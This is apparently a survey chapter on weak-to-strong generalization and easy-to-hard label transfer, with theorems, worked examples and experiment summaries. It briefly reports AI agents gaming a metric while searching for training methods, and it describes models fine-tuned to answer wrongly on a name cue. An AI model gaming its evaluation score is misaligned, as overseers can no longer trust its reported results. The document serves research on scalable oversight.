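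Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use a similar idea to remove unwanted features from a probe. They ask a model about the same case in several ways, such as "Is the answer correct?" with different reply formats, and record how the activations change. Since the case is the same each time, the changes come from the wording. They find the directions, usually about eight, along which the activations change most consistently, and remove them from the probe. Finding and removing these directions requires no labels, although they used correct labels to train the probe itself.

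When the question changed to "Is the answer incorrect?", the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.650. Removing the directions raised it to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a probe trained on that question. On judging whether a reply was safe, removing them raised the AUROC from 0.480 to 0.891.

The group might remove an expert's influence the same way, by recording activations for each proof with and without the expert's verdict. Jang and colleagues didn't test this. The method would also require features that the group can change without changing the label. An expert's verdict is easy to change this way, but rewriting a political statement to lean the other way would usually change what it claims, and perhaps whether it is true.

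## Students that outperform their weak labels

Weak labels give a method outside information about which division of the data to look for. If hurried students mark all 10,000 proofs and are usually right, their marks should match validity better than they match topic or format. But a model trained on these marks might learn to reproduce them, including the mistakes.

Strong models often do better than that. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, whose training costs ranged over seven orders of magnitude. Each experiment had three steps:

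1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and have it label new cases.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

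If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. The results varied a lot by task.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
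| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each supervising a larger one |
| Predicting which chat replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the replies themselves, without preference labels |

The language results may be too optimistic, because the large models had probably read similar questions and answers during pretraining. So Burns and colleagues also tested image models pretrained without labels. An older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy supervised a model that could reach 74.9% with correct labels. The student scored 64.2%, closing 42% of the gap between the two.

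The confidence loss trains the student partly on its own verdicts. Let $p$ be the student's probability that a proof is valid, $w$ the supervisor's probability, and $\hat p$ the student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1. With CE for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the student minimizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p,w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(p,\hat p).$$

This is the same as training toward the target $(1-\alpha)w+\alpha\hat p$. Suppose the supervisor gives a proof a 20% chance of being valid ($w = 0.2$), but the student leans toward "valid" ($\hat p = 1$). With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, which moves the student further from the supervisor. Like entropy minimization, this loss favors confident predictions, and therefore a boundary through a region with few examples. The weak labels then only need to locate that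 boundary roughly.

The method also assumes balanced labels, because it sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounds to "valid." If only 10% of the proofs were valid, it would wrongly mark at least 40% of all the proofs as valid. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the share of valid proofs from the supervisor's predictions, but hurried students who pass too many proofs would make that estimate too high.

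### Scattered mistakes and clustered ones

Training on wrong labels can produce right answers. Suppose 100 valid proofs have similar activations, and the students mark 70 of them valid and 30 flawed.

If the 30 mistakes are scattered among the correct labels, a model that labels similar proofs alike cannot reproduce them. It must give all 100 proofs one label, and "valid" matches 70 of the training labels while "flawed" matches only 30. The trained model therefore labels all 100 proofs correctly, although it disagrees with 30% of its training labels. Even if the model used only the 25 nearest proofs, each labeled correctly with probability 70%, the majority label would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

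Now suppose the 30 wrongly marked proofs all use an unfamiliar method, and the model represents that method clearly. These proofs form their own cluster, and all of them are labeled "flawed." A boundary between the two clusters fits all 100 marks, so the model copies every mistake and scores 70%, the same as the students, and more marks of the same kind would only make it more certain.

When Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a probe that used only some of the student's features, the student could easily copy the probe's mistakes and improved on it very little. They also flipped the labels of the longest inputs, and the student learned these mistakes much faster than it learned a real supervisor's.

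### When neighbors correct the labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns the example of scattered mistakes into a theorem. It assumes that wrongly labeled cases have enough correctly labeled neighbors. A proof's neighbors might be all its fluent paraphrases, or all the proofs within some distance in the student's representation. Theories of label noise usually assume instead that a random process corrupts the labels, but a weaker model's mistakes are not random, since it would give the same proof the same label every time.

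Take the valid proofs that the teacher has labeled. Let $G$ be the ones it labeled correctly and $B$ the ones it labeled wrongly, and write $N(U)$ for all the neighbors of proofs in a set $U$. Expansion holds with constants $c$ and $q$ if every subset $U$ of $G$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of $G$ satisfies

$$P(N(U)\mid B)>c\,P(U\mid G).$$

With $c$ = 0.9, for example, any half of the correctly labeled proofs must neighbor at least 45% of the wrongly labeled ones. The condition only has to hold for subsets that some classifier available to the student could pick out.

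Suppose the student gives neighboring proofs the same label. If it is right about a proof the teacher labeled correctly, it is also right about that proof's wrongly labeled neighbors. To copy the teacher's mistakes, it would have to get many correctly labeled proofs wrong, which would raise its training error.

Let α be the teacher's error rate, $d$ the share of proofs on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and ρ the share on which the student is inconsistent with its own answers for neighboring proofs. If $d$, ρ and $q$ are small enough, then

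$$\text{student's error}\;\le\; d+\alpha\Big(1-\tfrac32c\Big)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho.$$

In the example with scattered mistakes, α and $d$ are both 0.3. If $c$ = 0.9 and the student is perfectly consistent, the bound is 0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.195. The student's true error is zero, so the bound is loose, but it still guarantees an improvement on the teacher's 30%. When the mistakes form their own cluster, they have no correctly labeled neighbors, so only the obvious bound $d+\alpha$ remains, which is 30% for a student that copies every label.

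Lang and colleagues also bound the error on cases that the teacher skipped. This requires the skipped cases to have neighbors among both the correctly and the wrongly labeled ones. For a consistent student the error is then at most

$$\max\Big(q,\;\frac{d-c\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}\Big).$$

If the marks are wrong on 10% of the proofs, the student model disagrees with 15% of the marks, and $c$ = 0.9 and $q$ = 0.05, then the error on unmarked proofs is at most 8.3%. Co-training is a special case of the theorem with $c$ = 1. If the students marking the proofs skip every one that uses an unfamiliar method, the skipped proofs may have no marked neighbors, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

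Earlier theorems of this kind required the student to give all of a case's neighbors the same label, for at least most cases. Lang and colleagues prove a version for students that give most of the neighbors the same label, but their version requires that expansion not depend on a small number of links between proofs.

### Checking expansion on real data

The test of the condition used movie reviews and a very crude teacher, which labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible," negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counted words could reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing else. The student in the test was instead a linear classifier on the activations of SentenceBERT, a model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar representations.

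A finite set of reviews may contain no two that are paraphrases of each other, so Lang and colleagues generated neighbors. They had a paraphrasing model rewrite reviews without either word, and GPT-4 rewrite sentences to include the word that would produce the right label. For a set $U$, they could then calculate the ratio of the share of wrongly labeled reviews whose generated neighbor fell in $U$ to the share of correctly labeled reviews in $U$. Finding the exact set with the lowest ratio is impractical, so they trained many classifiers on different samples and took the lowest ratio among the resulting sets.

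| Reviews | Measured expansion | Rule's error | Student's error | Upper bound on student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 37% |

The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula. They correctly allow for the student's failure on positive reviews, where expansion was lower. On reviews with neither word, or equal numbers of both, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the theory captures a real effect, though it comes from one dataset and a heuristic that may have missed the worst set.

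The group with the proofs would find this test hard to use because it requires correct labels to identify the wrong marks. The guarantee for the estimate also has an error term of order $\sqrt{V/n}$, where $n$ is the number of wrongly marked proofs in the sample and $V$ measures the complexity of the sets. If $V$ is about 4,097, as for a linear probe on 4,096 activations, then 100 wrongly marked proofs give an error term of about 6, ignoring constants, while the expansion values that Lang and colleagues measured were all below 1.

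### The gain from disagreement

In the example with scattered mistakes, the student's disagreement with its labels was exactly what it gained in accuracy. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for numerical targets, such as a referee's score. They call the student's average squared disagreement with the teacher the misfit. Under their assumptions,

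$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit},$$

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth.

The proof treats every possible scoring rule as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their scores. The rules available to the student form a set, and training moves the student to the point in that set closest to the teacher. For example, if the set is the horizontal axis, the truth is at (0, 0) and the teacher is at (3, 4), the student ends up at (3, 0). By Pythagoras's theorem, the teacher's error of 25 is the sum of the student's error, 9, and the misfit between student and teacher, 16.

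More generally, let $t$ be the truth, $w$ the teacher and $s$ the student. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert w-t\rVert^2=\lVert w-s\rVert^2+\lVert s-t\rVert^2+2\langle w-s,\,s-t\rangle.$$

If the student's set is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, the student could move a little way from $s$ toward $t$. This can't bring the student closer to the teacher, because $s is already the closest point in the set. The last term is therefore zero or positive, which proves the inequality.

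This argument holds only if the truth is in the student's set. If the closest rule in the set is at squared distance ε from the truth, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Training on $n$ weak labels adds another term of order $n^{-1/4}$, so halving that term takes 16 times as many labels. Fitting a linear layer on fixed activations gives a convex set, but fine-tuning a whole network usually doesn't. The result also doesn't cover classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy and replaces the convex set with combinations of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows.

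In experiments on synthetic data and on predicting molecular properties, the gain closely but not exactly matched the misfit. On one molecular dataset, the best student's error was 1.07, while the teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90, so the extra terms were not negligible.

However, disagreement with the weak labels does not by itself show that the student model has improved on them. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, so that the student model had the poorer representation, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student model lost. The group could easily calculate how far its model departs from the students' marks, but to count that as a gain, it would need to know that the model can represent validity and that the students' marks are not already closer to validity than the model's judgments are.

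### Too few weak labels, and too many

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows that a student can succeed even when its teacher is barely better than chance. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new cases well. It can happen when the model has many more features than training cases.

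In one theoretical model, both teacher and student are linear classifiers on Gaussian features. The teacher trains on $n$ correct labels and then labels $n^u$ new cases for the student. As $n$ grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, while the student's approaches 50% if $u$ is below a threshold and 100% if it is above. The threshold is 1.5 for one choice of parameters that satisfies the model's conditions. With that threshold, if the teacher had 100 correct labels, the student would need more than about 1,000 weak labels, ignoring constants.

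The student could represent the teacher's rule exactly, but it outperforms the teacher because the true direction is more prominent in the student's features than in the teacher's. The teacher's rule is slightly aligned with the true direction, and its errors are spread over many minor directions. With enough weak labels, the slight alignment adds up and the errors largely cancel out.

Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher when the weak labels greatly outnumber the features, because it then has enough data to identify the teacher's rule. The group's 10,000 marked proofs already outnumber the 4,096 activations, so adding marks might eventually lower a linear probe's accuracy. The model assumes that features are Gaussian and that the truth aligns with a single prominent direction. Real activations are not Gaussian and seldom have that alignment, so the theory doesn't show where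 the decline would start for them.

Burns and colleagues also found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from bounds on the student's error. The supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and the student must not train for too long.

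Later theory has mostly studied which of the teacher's errors the student inherits. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarizes 2025 analyses of high-dimensional linear models, including one by Ildiz and colleagues. In these analyses, the student inherits the teacher's errors in the directions that both models represent and shrinks them in the others. Other work, such as that of Medvedev and colleagues, attributes the student's advantage to regularization or to stopping training early.

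According to one formula, if a teacher's features have 10 relevant dimensions and the student shares 3 of them, then with plenty of weakly labeled data, the part of the student's error that comes from noise in the teacher's own training falls to about 30% of the teacher's. More unlabeled data won't remove the remaining 30%, because the student has learned it as though it were true. A teacher and student with different representations therefore make a better pair than two similar models.

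### When the student learns the mistakes

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, the largest students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but it may depend on the supervisor. The supervisors were small language models, and the students had not been trained to predict such models' answers. Pretraining on human text, however, teaches a model what people tend to think, so it may copy human mistakes much more easily.

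Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt ("I think this is correct. What do you think?") to see what happens when copying is trivial. The recovered share of the gap fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. The equivalent danger for the group is that the students' marks fit a direction for human belief better than they fit validity.

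A teacher can also make mistakes by relying on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of bird photographs. Most water birds appear in front of water, so a teacher may rely on the background, which fails for the minority of birds in unusual places. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority's share of the teacher's training data and $\eta_u$ its share of the data that the teacher labels for the student.

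In the paper's regression model, the student improves on its teacher if the two shares are equal and there are enough weak labels. One explanation is that the teacher's mistakes on the two groups cancel out, on average, in the mix it was trained on. In a different mix they don't fully cancel, and the student learns the remaining error. When teacher and student represent the background in unrelated ways, the student's error from this source is proportional to $(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2$. On a balanced test set, the teacher's is proportional to $(0.5-\eta_\ell)^2$. With $\eta_\ell$ = 0.4 and $\eta_u$ = 0.1, the student's error from this source is nine times the teacher's, which can offset all the student's other gains.

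Tests on four image datasets showed the same pattern. Surprisingly, when the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, making the student's data more balanced reduced the gain. Liu and colleagues improved results in 67 of 70 comparisons by retraining the student on the cases it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the weak labels less. When the teacher's data was unbalanced and the student's was not, part of the benefit came from discarding minority cases, which is worrying for a group whose minority cases might be polished proofs that contain a gap.

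### Why accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value

If students inherit only some of a teacher's errors, the most accurate teacher may not produce the best student. In the geometric example above, the teacher at (3, 4) had an error of 25, and its student had an error of 9. A teacher at (4, 0) would have a smaller error of 16, but the student can represent all of that error, so the student's error would also be 16.

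Li and Cai prove that this can make ordinary ways of combining supervisors arbitrarily worse than the best one. Weighting supervisors by their accuracy, or by how their errors correlate, can give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors don't harm the student, and can favor one whose small errors the student learns in full.

The group also cannot work out a supervisor's value from unlabeled data, even an unlimited amount. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the correct labels differ. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. Without correct labels, any method for judging whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

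To choose the best weights for $m$ supervisors, the group needs to learn at most $m-1$ unknown numbers about the truth, however many activations the model has. With three kinds of marker, such as students, referees and a smaller model, it would need at most two. A modest number of expert reports could therefore be enough, unless the candidates are so similar that telling them apart takes many labels. These results assume squared loss and a student that is linear in its labels, such as a linear layer on fixed activations, so they don't cover fine-tuning a whole model.

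### Many weak labels or a few good ones

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) examines how much of a limited labeling budget to spend on experts. A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on the kind of mistakes the cheaper labelers make.

Suppose the group can afford either 20 expert reports or 2,000 student marks. If each mark is right with probability $a$ and the errors are independent, averaging the marks shrinks the signal by a factor of $2a-1$. One mark is then worth roughly $(2a-1)^2$ of a correct label when the two classes overlap heavily.

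| Accuracy of each mark | Value of one mark, in reports | Value of 2,000 marks, in reports |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.01 | 20 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 80 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 320 |

At 55% accuracy, spending the money on marks or on reports works equally well, and above that marks are much better. But if all the students pass polished proofs with a certain kind of gap, no number of marks will reveal the mistake. Spending half the budget on each would buy 1,000 marks for placing the boundary and 10 reports. If such proofs make up 10% of the collection, 10 reports have a 65% chance of including at least one, compared with 88% for 20 reports. Splitting the money therefore makes sense when the group suspects a shared mistake but can't rule out that most errors are random.

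Experiments support training on both weak and correct labels. Burns and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on a set of language tasks, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels averaged 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels first and then training a probe on correct ones averaged 78%. Although many of the weak labels were wrong, fine-tuning on them made the correct answers easier for a probe to read from the model's activations. Li and Cai prove that, in a Gaussian model, combining weak supervisors with correct labels can beat every method that uses the correct labels alone. This happens when there are few correct labels relative to the complexity of the target and the weak supervisors together capture most of the signal.

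Burns and colleagues tried discarding doubtful weak labels, keeping only the 5% to 20% of cases on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

### Searching for better methods with AI agents

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better ways of training on weak labels (*Automated Alignment Researchers*). The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total across the agents, and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

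The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each started from a deliberately vague direction and had its own workspace, a shared forum and access to a server that scored its methods. The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production.

The way the agents searched may help explain this. The recovered share of the gap can be calculated only with correct labels, so every score gave the agents a little information about those labels. Luck also inflates the best score in a long search. If 200 methods each truly recovered 20% of the gap and the scores had a standard error of 5 points, the best would appear to recover about 34%. That much luck can't explain a score of 97%, so the winning method probably worked on the models and data it was developed for, but relied on something specific to them. Anthropic's technical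 account reports that the agents gamed the score in ways the researchers hadn't expected, and it stresses the need for metrics that agents can improve without overfitting.

Methods found by search can transfer well. A later paper with the same name, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), used agents to reduce failures such as deception, and the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, though that task doesn't involve weak labels. The group with the proofs couldn't run either kind of search directly on its own problem because it has no correct labels to score the methods against. It would have to search on tasks with known answers and then rely on the winning method to transfer.

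## Labels that exist only for easy cases

Most theorems in semi-supervised learning assume that the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same distribution. Voting within a cluster, for example, works because experts check a random sample of the cluster. On a superhuman task, however, the labeled cases are the ones people could check. If the group's mathematicians can label only the 1,500 shortest proofs, they have no labels for proofs like the 8,500 longer ones that still need verdicts.

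Using labels from one distribution to make predictions about another goes by the name of domain adaptation. Researchers often assume covariate shift, which means that the inputs differ between the two distributions but the labeling rule doesn't:

$$P_{\text{easy}}(X)\neq P_{\text{hard}}(X),\qquad P_{\text{easy}}(Y\mid X)=P_{\text{hard}}(Y\mid X).$$

The labeling rule can change if X is the activations, but not if X is the full text of a proof, because the text determines whether the proof is valid. An expert can reject a proof at the first error but has to check every line to accept one. Suppose half of the proofs in some region of the activations are valid, and the experts finish checking 60% of the flawed ones but only 30% of the valid ones. Then only a third of the labeled proofs in that region are valid.

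Even when covariate shift holds, meaning the labeling rule is the same for easy and hard proofs, it helps only where labels exist. The group can give labeled proofs more weight in regions where hard proofs are more common, but a region with no easy proofs has no labeled proofs to reweight, so the group has never observed the labeling rule there.

### Two rules that agree on every easy case

The labels on easy proofs fit at least two rules, "true" and "what a competent referee would say."

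| Proof | Has a label? | Truth | Competent referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | yes | valid | valid |
| Short with an error | yes | flawed | flawed |
| Long and correct | no | valid | valid |
| Long with a gap too subtle for referees | no | flawed | valid |

Suppose the two rules differ on 1,700 of the hard proofs, or 20%. A learning method receives the same proofs and labels whichever rule the group wants, so it returns the same verdicts. Each verdict on those 1,700 proofs matches exactly one of the rules. The method therefore gets at least 850 of the hard proofs wrong, or 10%, under at least one rule.

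Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used this kind of argument to show that covariate shift is not enough, even with either of two further assumptions:

- Some classifier in the class under consideration is accurate on both easy and hard cases. Both rules in the table could meet this condition, since each would be perfectly accurate if it were the right one.
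- The easy and hard inputs have similar distributions. Suppose easy and hard proofs alternate along a line, with 1,000 of each. Any stretch of the line then contains nearly the same share of both, but the easy proofs could all be flawed and the hard ones all valid.

In both cases, for any method and any amount of data, there is a labeling that satisfies the assumptions but for which the method has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the hard cases wrong.

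The two further assumptions are sufficient together, even without covariate shift. An earlier result that Ben-David and colleagues cite bounds how much the error of any classifier $h$ in the class can change:

$$|\mathrm{err}_{\text{hard}}(h)-\mathrm{err}_{\text{easy}}(h)|\le\lambda+d.$$

Here λ is the lowest total of easy and hard error that any one classifier in the class can reach. Two classifiers in the class may disagree on a different share of easy inputs than of hard ones, and the distance $d$ is twice the largest such difference. The group can estimate $d$ from unlabeled proofs, but estimating λ requires labels on hard proofs. When the inputs are activations, a linear probe can probably tell long proofs from short ones, in which case $d$ has its maximum value of 2 and the bound guarantees nothing.

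Reweighting can reduce accuracy on the hard proofs. Suppose each proof has a score, and the method looks for a cutoff below which proofs count as valid. The labeled proofs are valid up to the 85th percentile, flawed from there to the 95th, and valid above it. The hard proofs all score in that top range. The best cutoff for the labeled proofs is the 85th percentile, which classifies every hard proof as flawed. Reweighting toward the hard proofs moves the cutoff to the top of the range and classifies them all as valid. Either cutoff could be right about every hard proof or wrong about every one, and the available data would be the same in both cases.

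Unlabeled hard cases can be useful under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if a simple classifier is perfect on the hard cases. But they found settings where most of that data can be unlabeled hard cases, while the number of easy labels needed stays at the ordinary level.

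### Passing labels from group to group

Unlabeled hard proofs could help by connecting to easy ones. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) assumes that cases fall into many small groups, each with a single label and both easy and hard members. One group might be induction proofs that omit the base case. Experts can spot this error in short proofs, and the label "flawed" could then spread to the long ones.

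The theorem starts with a teacher, a classifier trained on the easy labels, and has four conditions:

- Every hard group has an easy counterpart. The group's share of all hard cases is at most $r$ times its share of all easy ones.
- In the easy part of each group, the teacher gives the right label more often than any other, by a margin of at least γ. With two labels, an accuracy of 80% gives γ = 0.6.
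- Small changes to a case, such as paraphrasing a proof, rarely change its true label. The share of cases where they can is below μ.
- Each group satisfies a form of expansion. Any part of it that makes up at most half has a neighborhood at least $c$ times as large, or covering the whole group.

The learner considers only classifiers whose verdicts are equally stable under small changes. Of these, it chooses the one that agrees most with the teacher on easy cases. If it split a group between two labels, expansion would put many cases next to a case with the other label, and the verdicts would no longer be stable. It therefore has to give most groups nearly uniform labels, and the teacher's majority on the easy part determines which label each group gets. The error on hard cases is at most

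$$\max\Big(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\Big)\,\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}.$$

With $c$ = 2, $r$ = 2, γ = 0.6 and μ = 0.001, this is 8%, even if the teacher is wrong about every hard case. With μ = 0.01, it is 80%, so the truth has to be very stable under small changes.

Labels from easy cases can fail to extend correctly to hard ones in several ways. If an error occurs only in long proofs, such as a circular argument spread over 50 pages, its group has no easy examples, so $r$ is infinite and there is no guarantee. If only a few proofs link the easy and hard parts of a group, $c$ is close to 1. At $c$ = 1.05, the leading factor rises from 3 to 41. If the changes that define neighbors include altering a sign, they connect valid proofs to flawed ones and can spread the wrong label.

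A further problem with proofs is that the changes least likely to affect validity usually don't affect difficulty either. A paraphrased 50-page proof, for example, is about as hard to check as the original. The group would need changes that make a proof harder to check without affecting its validity, such as replacing a cited lemma with a correct proof of it.

Cai and colleagues also allow a third unlabeled set, such as proofs of medium length, to connect the other two. The bound then grows as the easy or hard cases make up less of this set.

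None of this shows whether the labels that spread to hard proofs match the truth or a competent referee's verdicts. If both labeling rules met the conditions with the same constants, the learner's error rate measured against either rule would be within the bound, so the two rules could disagree at a rate of at most twice the bound. If they disagree on hard proofs more often than that, at least one of them fails the conditions, but the unlabeled proofs don't show which.

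An experiment with images supports the basic idea. The training and test images of each class came from different subclasses, like dogs of different breeds. A classifier trained only on the labeled subclasses was 56.7% accurate on the new ones. Training it to keep its predictions stable when the unlabeled images were altered raised this to 72.6%, while two methods that tried to make the model represent both sets of images similarly reached 61.0% and 64.0%. Accuracy on the original subclasses was about 91%, so a large gap remained. Every new subclass belonged to a known class, so a known label could spread to it.

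### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Early experiments with language models suggested that easy labels might be enough without any such chain. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained or prompted Llama 2 models with easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

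$$\frac{\text{accuracy with easy data}-\text{accuracy with no data}}{\text{accuracy with hard data}-\text{accuracy with no data}}.$$

Across four datasets and six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, giving a 70-billion-parameter model easy labeled examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard ones gave over no labeled examples. Ten high-school science questions in the prompt helped with college questions as much as ten college ones did. Recovery was lower when the difficulty gap was wider. For college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues think the examples elicit knowledge the model already has, and that their difficulty hardly affects this.

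*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used easy labels to train an evaluator instead. The researchers used solutions to competition math problems at levels 1 to 3, but none at levels 4 and 5. They trained a reward model to judge solutions to the easy problems, then used it to score attempts at both easy and hard ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning from these scores raised overall accuracy from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above an earlier model trained on every level. But accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and only from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones, about three more problems out of 262. The evaluator helped more on hard problems when they used it to choose among many attempts.

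Adding hard problems without answers lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7% with one training algorithm. With another, adding them along with the evaluator's step-by-step scores raised accuracy from 15.3% to 16.0%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in a more detailed study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the answers of thousands of language models to estimate how difficult each question is for a model. They then sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighboring levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew. At some levels, the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

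Difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models on one set of math problems and 0.49 on another. This may explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, because questions that are easy for people could include many that are hard for models. The group's labels depend on what people can check, so its situation resembles the earlier experiments in that respect. But if the unchecked proofs are also harder for the model than any labeled one, the results of Kordi and colleagues are more relevant.

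### Models trained to err on cue

In those experiments, the models had no reason to give answers they could recognize as false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such a reason by fine-tuning 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob." In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counted as correct if its first digit was one too high.

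They trained probes on Alice's questions, where the truth and the model's output agree, and tested them on Bob's. The best probe, a supervised one that used contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the performance gap between a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. It recovered 75% when it was also trained on only the easiest quarter of the questions and tested on the hardest quarter.

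The probes did better than the impossibility results might suggest. The training labels fit both "true" and "what the model will output," but the probes mostly followed the truth. In Jayabahu's game, by contrast, a probe trained on honest trials had its sign reversed on deceptive ones. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. The team chose the earliest layer that still worked well on the training questions, a rule that needs no labels for hard questions.

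Unlabeled hard questions made the label-free probes worse. The table shows how much of the gap each probe recovered on Bob's hard questions.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 54% | 15% |
| First principal component of pair differences | 54% | 36% |

Even in the right-hand column, the researchers used correct labels to choose the sign. Mixing the two names may have made another feature more salient than truth, but they did not test this explanation. Training these probes without labels gave no advantage, although they were less likely than supervised probes to follow Bob's answers.

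Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, and Mallen and colleagues trained the same models to give correct answers for Alice. A model that learned only from human judgments might not represent the truth about hard proofs as clearly.

### Learning which weak labels to trust

Easy labels can also help identify when a weak teacher is likely to be right. In *Trust Functions*, a small network uses the teacher's activations at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The network is trained on labeled problems, then scores the teacher's answers to unlabeled ones. Only the highest-scoring answers go into the student's training data.

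For mathematics, the network learned from one set of competition problems and selected answers to a second set. The student was tested on a third set, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the teacher scored only 4.3%.

| Training for an 8-billion-parameter student | Score on AIME |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9% |
| Randomly selected weak labels | 26.0% |
| Weak labels selected by the network | 26.6% |
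| Correct labels | 27.4% |

The selected labels recovered 91% of the benefit of correct labels, compared with 84% for randomly selected ones. The gap was much larger in some tests of general knowledge. For one 13-billion-parameter student, selection raised the recovered share from 12% to 96%.

These results don't show that the network is reliable on the hardest cases. About 31% of the labels it kept on the unlabeled math problems were wrong, and it tended to select easier problems. From the group's 8,500 unchecked proofs, it might therefore select mostly the ones that experts could almost have checked. It also became less reliable when the format of the task changed.

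The paper offers a way to control the share of wrong labels, but it requires some correct labels from the target task. Suppose experts check $n$ of the selected proofs and find that a share $\hat r$ of the labels is wrong. With probability $1-\delta$, the true share is at most

$$\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

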